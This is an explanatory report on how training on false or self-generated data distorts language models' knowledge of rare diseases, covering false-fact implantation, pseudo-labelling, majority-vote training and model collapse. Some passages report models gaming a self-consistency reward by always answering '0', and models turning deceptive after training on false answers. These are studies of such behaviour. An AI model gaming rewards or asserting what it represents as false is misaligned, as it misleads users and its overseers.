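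Changing the cited sources and adding a warning, either of which would make a human reader more careful, had surprisingly little effect. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made no real difference. A notice at the top of every document, stating that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, helped only with the blatant claims. When asked, the models could easily identify the documents as false from the notice, but they learned the contents anyway. Labeling a generated patient case "synthetic, unverified" is therefore poor protection if the case stays in the training set.

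A model should be especially prone to accepting errors about rare diseases, because it has little earlier knowledge that contradicts them. Slocum and colleagues' results support this. A model accepted a false answer more readily if it had assigned that answer a higher probability before training, and this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. In Churina and colleagues' experiments, however, concrete and common facts shifted the most, while specialised ones stayed comparatively stable. The two groups used different measures. Churina and colleagues compared the probabilities of two short answers, and a model may more easily move a lot of probability to a common word like "ball" than to an unfamiliar technical term. Their models were also much smaller. Neither experiment compared rare diseases with common ones, so the question is still open.

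### When the false statement is in the prompt

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, also varied the number of documents per fact, but they measured the share of responses in which a model acted on a new false claim as if it were its own knowledge, without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about 40 false facts, with each fact stated in the prompt before its document. Then they tested it on 80 false facts it had not been trained on, again stating each one in the prompt.

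The untrained model did this in 8% of responses. The figure was 21% with either one or 10 documents per training fact, 28% with 100, and 32% with 500. (The appendix table gives 8% for the untrained model, although a sentence in the appendix gives it as the result for one document.) A hospital therefore can't use these numbers to work out how many wrong cases would make a model accept one particular mistake.

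Adding more facts had a larger effect than adding more documents about the same facts. On simple questions, the model's acceptance of new false claims rose from 9% without training to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. This suggests that training a model on many false statements might make it more likely to accept new ones. However, Sutradhar and Roger were trying to produce this effect, and training data with accidental errors might not produce it.

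The untrained model is more relevant to a chatbot that reads web pages. It went along with the false claim in 30% of responses, counting those in which it named the prompt as its source. A claim in the prompt can affect an answer after a single reading, without any training.

### A disease that never existed

In early 2024, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented an eyelid condition called bixonimania, supposedly linked to blue light from screens. They published two blog posts and two preprints (papers that have not gone through peer review) about it, according to Smithsonian Magazine. They filled the preprints with warnings, giving the lead author a name that meant "lying loser", stating in the methods section that the whole paper was made up, and thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise in the acknowledgements.

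Futurism reports that Microsoft's Bing Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity's search engine all presented bixonimania as real. Perplexity estimated that it affected one person in 90,000, which would make it a rare disease. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström recalls that when she described the symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the alternatives and mentioned long hours at a screen.

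An article in the medical journal *Cureus* then cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition. The journal retracted the article on 30 March 2026, after *Nature* asked about it.

Retrieval probably explains most of the bixonimania case, though people often describe it as a case about training data. In retrieval, a chatbot searches the web and adds the pages it finds to its prompt before it answers. Reuther (2026) writes in *Fake Diseases and Fake Papers* that chatbots were diagnosing people with the condition within weeks. Developers usually need months to train and release a new model, so the earliest answers can hardly have come from training. The four fake documents were also far fewer than the hundreds or thousands used in the training experiments, but retrieval needs only one. Nobody else was using the word "bixonimania", so a search for it would have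 found little except the fakes.

Training may have contributed later. Osmanovic Thunström says that many language models learn from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, which can include blogs and preprints. With an invented disease, no correct documents compete with the false ones, so $\rho$ is close to 1. But she also says that chatbots now read the web in real time. Separating the two explanations would require questioning the same models with web search switched off, and she doesn't describe doing so in the interview.

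The distinction matters for fixing such an error, because taking down a page stops a chatbot from retrieving it but doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. The two routes can also reinforce each other. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal article made the disease look more credible to language models. If so, an error that began as a search result gained support from a peer-reviewed source, and the next training set could include both.

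### Mistakes on other questions

A model that has learned a false claim may bring it up unasked. Slocum and colleagues trained one on the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the rare nerve disease ALS, had excellent trial results and won unanimous support for its approval. In fact, the approval was controversial, and the drug was later withdrawn. When they asked the model how US regulators evaluate drugs for rare neurological diseases, it gave Relyvrio's "remarkable 37% reduction in functional decline" as an example. It also mentioned the drug in advice for someone writing a novel.

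Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text made these intrusions less frequent but did little to weaken the false beliefs. A developer who dilutes flawed synthetic cases with general text may therefore get a model that still has the error but shows it less often.

Tian and Rizoiu tested how the false fact affects a decision that depends on it. They built a game in which a simple program picks a country's capital from eight cards. The program sends the model seven questions, each about whether the capital is in a certain group of four cities, and then picks the card that best fits the answers. It can correct one wrong answer. Because the program never changes, any change in its choices must come from the model.

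After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models preferred the false capital on 95.8–100% of direct questions. But in the game, they chose the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same amount of truthful training.

It could also make the damage look milder. Gemma-2-9B chose the right card 88.1% of the time after truthful training and 61.7% after false training, a loss of 26.4 points. Only 10.3 of those points came from choosing the false capital. The other 16.1 came from games in which a mixture of true and false answers led the model to a third city. At the lower dose of 500 statements, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases, but 26 of the 63 games in which its choice changed from the true capital to the false one came from those 15 cases.

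A hospital could have the same problem. It might ask its model when the disease begins, get the answer "infancy", and conclude that the error is absent, even though the model still ranks the disease too low for a sick baby. The sensible test is to give the model whole cases and check its diagnoses.

Retraining on the truth did not always help either. In one of Tian and Rizoiu's experiments, false statements had completely replaced the true ones in the training data. After correction, the models preferred the true capital on at least 96.4% of direct comparisons but won 10.8% of games, slightly worse than picking cards at random. Models that had never seen the false statements won 88.4% after the same correction. When the false statements had been added to the true ones instead of replacing them, the models won 82.7% after correction. It seems much safer to keep correct documents in the training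 set from the start than to add them afterwards.

These experiments used a large share of false text. In the runs with the two small Qwen2.5 models, false documents made up 21–35% of the training text. A second study by Tian and Rizoiu is closer to an accidental error, with false passages making up 1.76% of the text. It used Facebook posts claiming that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. According to the police, 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged over deliberately lit fires.

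After training on the posts, 15 of 36 model answers included the claim that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 gave the number 183, and the others gave a different one, such as 13 or 133. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the wording and the number separately, the phrase about arson arrests produced the false story even next to the correct figure of 24. Similarly, a model might fail to reproduce the age of onset of 40 given in its training data and still describe the disease as one of adults. The study tested only one false story, on small models. Supplying the correct distinctions in the prompt removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers tested, so a good source in the prompt can help even if the model is unchanged.

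Whether false facts damage a model's general abilities is less clear. Churina and colleagues report that scores on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, dropped severely after training with false statements and only slightly after training without them. Yet their 7-billion-parameter models got better at formal logic, which learning false facts, such as that hockey players hit a ball, does not easily explain. In Tian and Rizoiu's tests on MMLU, a broad exam, a model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points lower than before, but training on true statements accounted for all but 0.31 of those points. A model trained on a false claim about the spleen lost 8 points, again almost entirely because of the extra training. Without a comparison to training on true statements, a developer could blame false facts for damage that any narrow training would have done.

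### Learning to say what the model "knows" is false

Even when a model doesn't accept an error, training on it can affect the model's behaviour in other domains. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. None was harmful in itself. They then asked the model unrelated questions and counted misaligned answers, those that a grader judged to show harmful or deceptive attitudes. After training on slightly wrong mathematics, 4% of the answers were misaligned, compared with more than 60% after training on the most absurdly wrong mathematics.

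They then tested 12 recent news events, changing one fact at a time. All the models learned to state the false version, but they differed in how strongly their internal activity still favoured the true one. The stronger this preference, the more misaligned the model became, with a correlation of 0.96 on one set of questions and 0.77 on another. For 11 of the 12 facts, misalignment was lower when the training answers fitted the false fact into a coherent story. Such answers also made the model more likely to accept the false fact. One possible explanation is that a model trained to assert what it represents as false learns to be dishonest in general.

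Ordinary safety filters would miss almost all of these false facts. Llama Guard flagged at most 2.2% of the examples in any false-fact dataset, and a language model that scored texts for harm flagged at most 1.2%. Both flagged at least 76% of the examples in datasets of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

The results may not carry over directly to synthetic patients. In the experiments on the four subjects, every training answer was wrong, while a hospital's data might contain one error in twenty. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also trained only on questions and answers, not on documents like those of Slocum and colleagues. They didn't test facts from after the model's original training, which would be the closest match to facts about a rare disease on which a model has almost no information. If the pattern holds for such diseases, a wrong age of onset would probably not make the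 model dishonest, because nothing in its earlier training contradicts it. The model would accept the mistake, and the hospital would see no sign of it in the model's behaviour on other subjects.

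## What happens when a model labels or answers rare cases for itself?

In self-training, a model learns from diagnoses it made itself, whereas the diagnosis on a copied record or a generated variant comes from a doctor or a reference book. The hospital's developers train a model on their 20 confirmed cases of the rare disease and 2,000 common cases, then use it to estimate the probability of the rare disease for each of the 50,000 unchecked records. They keep the confident predictions, such as those above 95% or below 5%, and discard the rest. They treat the kept predictions as diagnoses, add those records to the confirmed ones and train the model again. They may run several rounds of this process.

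Suppose one unchecked patient has the same common disorder as the misdiagnosed patient. The model has learned the doctor's mistake, so it gives this patient a 96% chance of the rare disease, and the record passes the threshold. In standard training, a record moves the model's score for a disease in proportion to

$$y - p,$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $y$ is 1 if the label says the patient has the disease and 0 if it doesn't. The correct label would push the score down hard, by 0.96. The pseudo-label instead pushes it up by 0.04. That is a small push, but a record that could have corrected the mistake now supports it. After retraining, similar patients who had scored 93% may pass the threshold too.

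As with the rule that flagged 550 patients, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more wrong labels than right ones. If the model confidently flags 30 of the 50 true cases along with 0.2% of everyone else, it produces 30 right pseudo-labels and about 100 wrong ones. Together with the 20 confirmed patients, the rare class now has 150 examples, of which 101 are wrong, so the share of wrong labels has risen from 5% to 67% in one round. The 20 true cases the model missed can also do harm. Any that scored below 5% are added to the training data as patients without the disease, and they are probably the cases least like the original 20, which the hospital most needed.

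### Confirmation bias

When a model trains on its own wrong predictions, it becomes more certain of them and harder to correct. Researchers call this confirmation bias. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) focuses on the problem, notes that it is also called "noise accumulation", and traces the term "confirmation bias" to earlier work, including a 2017 paper by Tarvainen and Valpola.

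Researchers trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, giving each model the true labels of only some images and letting it label the rest. With plain pseudo-labelling, the models misclassified 11.4% of the validation images when given 4,000 true labels and 52.4% when given 500. Models trained on the true labels alone had test errors of about 19% and 44%, respectively. The two sets of runs differed in some training details, so the comparison is rough, but pseudo-labels seem to have helped when true labels were fairly plentiful and hurt when they were scarce. The researchers also found that the model's certainty about the images it got wrong rose sharply during training.

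Arazo and colleagues reduced the error with 500 true labels from 52.4% to 13.7% by making two changes. The first was mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportions, so that the model rarely trains on an absolute "yes" or "no". The second was to reserve at least 16 places in each training batch of 100 images for those with true labels, since a batch otherwise contained only about one. Either change alone left the error above 30%.

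The hospital could do the same, but it has far fewer true labels. If half of the 16 reserved places went to rare patients, each of the 20 would appear about 240 times in a single pass through the unchecked records. This repetition is useful for the 19 patients with correct diagnoses, but the model would also see the misdiagnosis about 240 times.

Pseudo-label accuracy may drop suddenly as true labels run out. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) gave a model 2, 5, 10 or 20 true labels per class in a toy problem with two crescent-shaped clusters of points. The final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 and 20 labels, and much worse with 2. Little changed after the first 25 of the 200 training steps, and better pseudo-labels helped most when the researchers supplied them at the start. Patients differ in many more ways than points on a plane,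 so the hospital can't rely much on these label counts.

### Pseudo-labels are skewed even when the data are not

Balanced data don't prevent these problems. In *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave FixMatch, a popular self-training method, four labelled images from each CIFAR-10 class and an equally balanced set of unlabelled ones. The pseudo-labels were still heavily skewed towards some classes throughout training. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, showed the same pattern on ImageNet, a balanced collection of 1,000 classes. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains.

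The main cause seems to be that some classes look alike. FixMatch often labelled ships as planes, and the ImageNet classes that CLIP predicted least often were usually those that looked most like other classes. Once the model had mislabelled a confusing image, it could almost never correct the mistake. Doctors miss many rare diseases by mistaking them for common ones. A model would therefore tend to label too few cases of such a disease, even if half of a hospital's patients had it.

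A stricter confidence threshold is the obvious remedy, but Wang and colleagues found that it could make the skew worse. A class that resembles others gets fewer confident predictions, so a higher threshold removes more of its examples. They instead adjust the model's score $f$ for each class before it assigns a pseudo-label:

$$\tilde f = f - \lambda \log \hat p.$$

Here $\hat p$ is the average probability the model has recently given that class, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. The correction shifts predictions away from classes the model predicts too often and toward those it predicts too rarely.

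However, the formula treats a neglected class the same way as one that really is rare. Suppose the model correctly gives the disease an average probability of 0.1%, and one patient a 1% chance. With $\lambda = 1$, the correction raises that patient's chance to 91%. The hospital would have to use a much weaker correction, and to choose one it would need to know roughly how common the disease is.

### Favouring the rare class assumes that its labels are right

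Class imbalance also makes self-training less effective. Takahashi (2022), in *The Role of Pseudo-Labels in Self-Training Linear Classifiers*, analysed repeated self-training mathematically for a simple classifier and two bell-shaped clusters of data. When one class was much larger, self-training still beat using the labelled data alone but fell well short of training on true labels. The classifier's weights grew too large relative to its offset, the constant that shifts the boundary towards one class. Takahashi nearly matched training on true labels by keeping the first classifier's offset fixed and moving gradually from probabilities to yes-or-no labels.

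Other researchers change which pseudo-labels enter the training set. Wei, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CReST*, keep more of them for rarer classes. If the $L$ classes run from the most common to the rarest, and $N_l$ is the number of labelled examples in class $l$, the method keeps this share of the pseudo-labels for class $l$:

$$\mu_l = \left(\frac{N_{L+1-l}}{N_1}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

If the most common of ten classes is 100 times the size of the rarest and $\alpha = 1$, the developers keep every pseudo-label for the rarest class and 1% of those for the most common, then retrain and repeat. On a version of CIFAR-10 with a 200-fold imbalance, this raised accuracy from 59.7% to 64.1%. A variant that also shifts the predictions towards rare classes, a little more each round, reached 67.7%. The shift has to be gradual because too strong a shift in the early rounds produces incorrect rare-class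 labels.

The method depends on the observation that the model rarely predicted a rare class but was nearly always right when it did. In one test, FixMatch found only 8.4% of the images in the rarest class, but 97.7% of the images it assigned to that class belonged there (a measure called precision).

But Wei and colleagues measured those percentages on a test set with 1,000 images in every class. The percentages therefore correspond to 84 right predictions and 2 wrong ones among the 9,000 images of other classes. At the same hit and false-alarm rates, the hospital's model would find about 4 of the 50 true cases among its unchecked patients and wrongly flag about 11 of the other patients. Precision would fall from 98% to roughly 28%, and the formula would still keep all of those labels.

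Tan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Adaptive Self-Training for Relation Extraction with Incompletely Annotated Training Data*, object to using frequency alone. They train models to find relationships in text, for example between a chemical and a disease. In their data, the model's predictions for some classes were all wrong, and a rule that favours rare classes would happily multiply them. Their method measures each class's precision $P_i$ and recall $R_i$, the share of true members found, on a separate labelled set, and keeps a share

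$$\mu_i = \left[P_i\,(1-R_i)\right]^{\beta}$$

of the pseudo-labels. A class whose predictions are right but few keeps most of them. A class whose predictions are all wrong keeps none.

On a biomedical dataset of chemicals, diseases and genes, they scored each method by F1, which combines precision and recall. The model without self-training scored 42.7, plain self-training 51.2, CReST 49.3 and their own method 54.0. CReST, which favours classes by frequency, thus did slightly worse than plain self-training, which does not. Their own method raised recall from 30% to 45% but lowered precision from 76% to 67%. In another of their experiments, plain self-training got worse after the second round, when the harm from new wrong labels began to outweigh the benefit of new right ones.

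This is the more sensible rule, but the hospital has too few rare patients to measure precision and recall reliably.

### Easy questions crowd out hard ones

Language models can train on whole worked answers that they have written themselves. Developers usually check these against a known result, which should prevent the worst of confirmation bias. Guo, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Counteracting Matthew Effect in Self-Improvement of LVLMs through Head-Tail Re-balancing*, show that this leaves a different problem. (LVLMs are large vision–language models, which take both pictures and text.)

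The developers used 7,183 maths questions with pictures for training and 797 for testing. In each of five rounds, the model wrote $K$ solutions to every question. A program kept those whose final answer matched the known one, without checking the reasoning, and the developers trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. This new model then wrote the solutions for the next round.

If the model attempts each question 16 times, a question it gets right 90% of the time yields about 14 training examples. One it gets right 5% of the time yields 0.8 on average, and 44% of such questions yield none. Guo and colleagues sorted the questions into five difficulty levels of roughly equal size. Of the answers that passed the check, 51.1% were to the easiest questions and only about 1.5% to the hardest. Over the rounds, questions that the model always got right made up a growing share of the training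 data, while those it got right a quarter of the time gradually dropped out. The researchers call this the Matthew effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

Answers to hard questions also shrank by an average of 56.5% by the fifth round, to 136 tokens. That made them shorter than the answers to easy questions, although hard questions had needed the longest answers at the start. Writing more answers per question helped only at first. After the first round, a model given 16 attempts per question was 3.89 points ahead of one given 4, but after the fifth it was 0.39 points behind.

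The group tried four ways of restoring the balance. Let $k_i$ be the number of correct answers among the $K$ attempts at question $i$. Threshold clipping keeps at most $L$ of them, where $L = 4$ in the main experiments. Repeat-based padding repeats the correct answers until the question has $K$ examples:

$$\{(q_i,\, r_{i,\,k \bmod k_i}) : 1 \le k \le K\},$$

where $q_i$ is the question and $r_i$ are its correct answers. Adaptive-weighted resampling gives the model another $K - k_i$ attempts, so that it tries hardest where it fails most. Guided resampling cuts a correct answer into steps, four in the main experiments, and has the model finish it from each intermediate point. It does this only for questions with $k_i < L$.

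The table gives the average score on three maths tests after the last round. In the second column, $a_i$ and $g_i$ are the extra correct answers that the two kinds of resampling produce.

| Method | Examples for question $i$ | Qwen2-VL-7B, $K=8$ | Qwen2-VL-7B, $K=16$ | InternVL2.5-4B, $K=8$ | InternVL2.5-4B, $K=16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | none | 31.18 | 31.18 | 41.66 | 41.66 |
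| Plain self-training | $k_i$ | 40.98 | 41.36 | 48.32 | 49.60 |
| Threshold clipping | $\min(k_i, L)$ | 41.78 | 42.43 | 49.36 | 47.94 |
| Repeat-based padding | $K$ if $k_i \ge 1$, otherwise 0 | 42.78 | 42.28 | 49.99 | 51.86 |
| Adaptive-weighted resampling | $k_i + a_i$ | 42.47 | 41.96 | 49.11 | 49.08 |
| Guided resampling | $k_i + g_i$ | 42.33 | 43.94 | 50.84 | 50.03 |

Self-training of any kind raised scores far more than the choice of method did. Padding and guided resampling beat the plain loop in all four settings, usually by one to three points, while the other two methods fell below it in one setting. For Qwen with 16 attempts, padding cut the easiest questions' share of examples from 51.1% to 24.8% and raised the hardest questions' share from 1.5% to 6.6%. If every question had actually received the same number of examples, each level would have had about 20%. The hardest level stayed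 far below that, probably because many of its questions had no correct answer to repeat.

### A right answer for the wrong reason

Padding also makes the most copies of the answers with the least support. Suppose the hospital's model makes 16 attempts at a rare case, and 15 wrongly diagnose an infection. The other names the right disease but argues that it always causes a fever, when only about 70% of patients have one. The program checks only the diagnosis, so it accepts the answer, and padding puts 16 copies of it in the training set. The next model may then learn to rule out the disease in the roughly 30% of patients without a fever. An easy case with 16 correct answers also gets 16 examples, but they are all different, so one bad argument would have little influence.

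Multiple-choice questions make it common for a model to reach the correct answer by chance. A model that guesses at random among four diagnoses has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Nearly every case would then produce an accepted answer, along with whatever reasoning accompanied the guess.

This danger is an inference from how padding works, which Guo and colleagues did not test. They classified errors only in wrong answers, so they don't report how many accepted answers had faulty reasoning. Some of their results suggest the danger is real, though. In a variant where the model also corrected its own failed answers, discarding corrections that reached the right result with little or no reasoning raised the average score from 42.87 to 44.19. When they pooled all 80 attempts that Qwen made over five rounds, padding lowered the average from 41.33 to 39.00, which they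 think may be due to excessive repetition. In the same test with 40 attempts by InternVL, padding raised the score by 1.79 points, so repetition isn't always harmful. Neither result distinguishes the effect of bad reasoning from that of a lack of variety.

### Error avalanches

Guo and colleagues had the right answers to check against. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) instead gave a small model the right answers only to easy problems and let it label harder ones itself. Because the problems were arithmetic, string copying and mazes, the researchers could count exactly how many of its labels were wrong.

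In the simplest case, a model first learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits, written with the units digit first. In each round, it answered 50,000 sums one digit longer than before, then trained on those answers and all the earlier data. It eventually added 100-digit numbers almost perfectly, though nobody had checked its answers. Self-training on unverified answers can therefore work over many rounds, provided that each step is small and the model gets nearly every answer right.

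With ordinary left-to-right addition, the same loop collapsed after a few rounds. Errors in the answers for one length made the model worse at the next length, so its next set of answers contained more errors. Lee and colleagues call this an error avalanche. Multiplication also failed, and after seven rounds a model trained on five-digit numbers got only 13.7% of six-digit products right. On mazes, the model's own labels got worse each round as the paths grew longer.

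To find out how much error would make the model's accuracy collapse, researchers inserted wrong answers into the backwards-addition data at round 5 or round 20 and continued training for five more rounds. Some wrong answers were random numbers of the right length, while others imitated the model's own mistakes, with digits off by one or missing near the end. The model tolerated errors up to a certain level, beyond which its accuracy crashed. It tolerated more errors at round 20 than at round 5, and the imitated mistakes did more harm than the random numbers.

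In a separate test, the model still performed adequately when the researchers replaced 80% of the answers in the newest set with random numbers. Random errors largely cancel out, but the model's own errors follow a pattern, and they did more damage than random labels that were wrong equally often. Patterned errors are more likely with a rare disease, because a model that confuses it with a common disorder will usually choose the same disorder each time.

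Lee and colleagues went back to 19-digit sums that the model had labelled wrongly and found that its accuracy on them fell with further rounds of training, though it could still improve at longer sums. The model had memorised the errors as exceptions, much as Feldman's theory would predict. This is tolerable for addition, because one rule covers every sum and thousands of correct examples teach it. An unusual form of a rare disease lacks both a general rule and thousands of correct examples.

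Training on more self-labelled data could make a model less accurate. The group had ten models label between 10,000 and 1 million sums, repeating the smaller sets so that each model trained on the same total number of examples. Among models that labelled less than 98% of these sums correctly, larger sets led to lower accuracy. This supports the suspicion that models learn a mistake more readily from many different wrong examples than from a few repeated ones.

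### What filtering achieved

Two filters stopped the errors from multiplying. One of them, used for ordinary addition, discarded answers much shorter than the longest in their batch, because the model's wrong answers were often too short. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% up to 70 digits.

For multiplication, they trained five models from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four of them agreed. On products of five-digit and six-digit numbers, the models were right 31% of the time on average, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were right. Combining the vote with the length filter gave nearly perfect results up to nine-digit numbers.

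The vote works because there are millions of ways to get a long product wrong, and independent models seldom make the same error. But it also discards many problems. If each of the five models had an independent 31% chance of being right on every problem, four or more would be right together on only about 3.5% of problems. The real figure is probably higher because some problems are easy for all of them, but then the remaining data overrepresent those easy problems. A hospital that used such a vote might get a clean training set with hardly any rare cases.

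The models also have to stay different from one another. When all five trained on the same self-labelled data, the vote worked less well on problems harder than those in training.

For mazes, Lee and colleagues compared a vote among three models with a program that checked the path exactly. The vote did about as well, and with it the models progressed from paths of 9 steps to paths of 30. A program that checked every move did much better than one that checked only whether the path ended in the right place. The weaker check resembles Guo and colleagues' filter, which checks only the final answer. This is some evidence that accepting correct answers reached through wrong steps does real harm.

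### When the majority is wrong

Developers of language models often take a majority vote over many answers from a single model, which takes less compute than training five models. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes the basic method. The model answers a question many times, the most common answer becomes the label, and reinforcement learning rewards every answer that matches it. This should help as long as the majority is right more often than a single answer.

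The condition matters separately for every question. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses questions with two possible answers. If each attempt has a probability $\rho$ of being right, and the model makes an odd number $m$ of attempts, the majority is wrong with probability

$$U_m = \sum_{j=(m+1)/2}^{m} \binom{m}{j}(1-\rho)^j\rho^{\,m-j}.$$

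For $\rho = 0.6$, the majority is right 79% of the time with 15 attempts and about 98% of the time with 101. For $\rho = 0.4$, it is right 21% and 2% of the time. More votes therefore raise accuracy on questions the model tends to get right and lower it on those it tends to get wrong. With many possible answers, the right one can win with less than half the votes, but only if the wrong votes are split among several answers. When the disease is rare, the wrong votes may well go mostly to a common disease that resembles it.

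Training then entrenches whichever answer won. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that rewarding the model's most likely answer drives that answer's probability towards 1, whether or not it is correct. Suppose a model gives the common disorder a 55% chance and the right, rare disease 45%, and each round of training doubles the odds of the rewarded answer. After five rounds, the common disorder has 97.5% and the rare disease 2.5%. A doctor who asked the model for a second opinion would have seen the right diagnosis as a close runner-up before training, but would rarely see it afterwards.

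*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same loop, in which correct attempts get no reward because they disagree with a wrong majority answer. It also found that, on several benchmarks, the share of wrong majority answers rose sharply with difficulty. The paper proposes giving more weight to votes that an outside tool has verified.

A model can also learn to agree with itself without answering the question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small Qwen model that was trained on science questions and rewarded when its answer matched the majority answer among its own attempts. By step 846 of training, it was giving "0" as its final answer to unrelated problems. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams and then answered 0. All its attempts gave the same final answer, so it earned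 the full reward.

*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines in accuracy in models trained on majority answers to maths questions. Accuracy stayed stable when the training also used reworded versions of each question, presumably because a trick that depends on one wording fails on another. Rewording would help less with a false belief, because a model that has learned the wrong age of onset will probably give it however the doctor phrases the question.

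None of this means that majority training usually fails. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verified ones, and describes the question of when label-free training works as unsettled. It also cautions that some gains have come from meaningless rewards or from test questions already in the training data, and that the training may mostly sharpen abilities the model already had.

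Those experiments used subjects such as mathematics and science, where researchers can look up the right answer afterwards. The hospital could try the vote on its 20 confirmed patients. If the majority answer was right for 12 of them, that would be far better than most doctors manage on rare diseases, but training on the vote would also teach the model to give the wrong diagnosis for the other eight with growing confidence. The hospital could identify those eight only because doctors had already diagnosed them.

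## What happens to rare knowledge over several generations of training on model output?

When each generation of a model learns from the output of the one before, rare items tend to disappear first, and simple counting explains much of this. Suppose 1% of the patients with some illness develop an unusual rash, and a hospital trains a model on the records of 100 of these patients. The chance that none of the 100 has the rash is

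$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

Suppose 1% of patients with an illness get a rash, and a model learns about the illness only from the records of 100 patients. There is a 37% chance that none of those patients has the rash. In that case the model will never write a case that includes it, and neither will any later model that learns only from its cases. If one of the 100 patients does have the rash, the model includes it in 1% of the cases it writes, and the next model, which learns from 100 of those cases, has the same 37% chance of losing the rash. The chance that the rash has disappeared is 37% after one generation, 53% after two and 73% after five. A symptom that half the patients have is practically certain to survive all five generations.

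An average across many hospitals would not show this loss. If a thousand hospitals did the same thing, the rash would still appear in about 1% of all their fifth-round cases, because it would make up nearly 4% of the cases at the 27% of hospitals where it survived. But each hospital has only its own chain of models. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) argues that language model developers can't afford to train many chains and average them, so it is more useful to know how likely a single chain is to fail.

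A larger sample helps only if it contains more examples of the rare item. If an item makes up a share $q$ of the data and the sample has $M$ records, the chance that the item is absent is about $e^{-qM}$, which depends only on $qM$, the expected number of examples. A disease that affects one patient in 50,000 is therefore as likely to be missing from 50,000 records as the rash is from 100. With five expected examples, the chance that the item is missing falls below 1%.

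### Where the idea of model collapse comes from

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made this argument widely known in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They call the process model collapse and distinguish an early stage, when the model loses the tail, from a late stage, when its output has little variety and bears little resemblance to the original data. In a pure counting process like the rash example, only one item eventually remains, and an item with share $q$ disappears with probability $1-q$, or 99% for the rash. Real models make further errors because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best possible fit. These errors can also add things that were never in the original data.

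Shumailov and colleagues tested repeated training on model output using OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, which they first trained on Wikipedia articles. Each generation wrote continuations of the training passages, and the next generation was trained on those continuations. The researchers measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next word under the model's predictions. Lower is better. The model trained on real articles scored 34. Later generations trained without any original articles did 20 to 28 points worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

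The paper that made model collapse famous also contains a simple remedy. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original articles in every round of training, performance, measured by perplexity, fell only slightly. But perplexity is an average over all the text, so a hospital can't tell from a good score whether the rare facts survived.

### Four generations of medical data

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, ran the same kind of loop on medical data. They trained a model on real data, had it generate a synthetic replacement for its training set, trained a new model on the replacement alone, and continued to the fourth generation. Because they used a new model each time, any decline came from the data and not from longer training. In all, they analysed more than 800,000 synthetic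 items.

| Task | Real training data | Model | Change by the fourth generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing chest X-ray reports | 216,307 reports | GPT-2 | Vocabulary fell from 12,078 words to about 200 |
| Writing general clinical notes | 790 notes, before setting some aside for testing | GPT-2 | Distinct medical terms fell from 656 to 222 |
| Writing glaucoma records | 1,000 records, before setting some aside for testing | Qwen3-8B | Terms for types of glaucoma fell by 78.5% |
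| Writing discharge instructions from a patient's diagnoses and medications | 9,464 summaries | GPT-2 medium | Useful instructions fell from 7.89 to 1.18 per 1,000 words |
| Writing reports from X-ray images | 9,781 images with reports | R2GenGPT | Vocabulary fell from 8,186 words to 94 |
| Generating X-ray images | 5,534 images | A diffusion model | Male share rose from 53% to 70% |

None of the sampled fourth-generation X-ray reports from GPT-2 mentioned a mass, a nodule or a fracture. The remaining diagnoses were mostly pneumonia, effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged heart, which were the most common ones. About 95% of the reports followed the same narrow template.

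The program's word-selection settings probably sped this up. They made GPT-2's likely words even likelier, then limited the choice to the most likely words that together made up 95% of the probability. If the model gives "nodule" a 1% chance at some point in a report and one other word 99%, these settings cut the chance of "nodule" to zero, even without bad luck in sampling. Many developers use similar settings, so the result is still relevant, but the loss might be slower with other settings.

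The vocabulary of the glaucoma records more than tripled, from 11,195 words to 37,456, while the terms doctors need to tell types of glaucoma apart were disappearing. Most of the growth came from irrelevant words. A developer who measured variety only by vocabulary size would have thought the model was improving.

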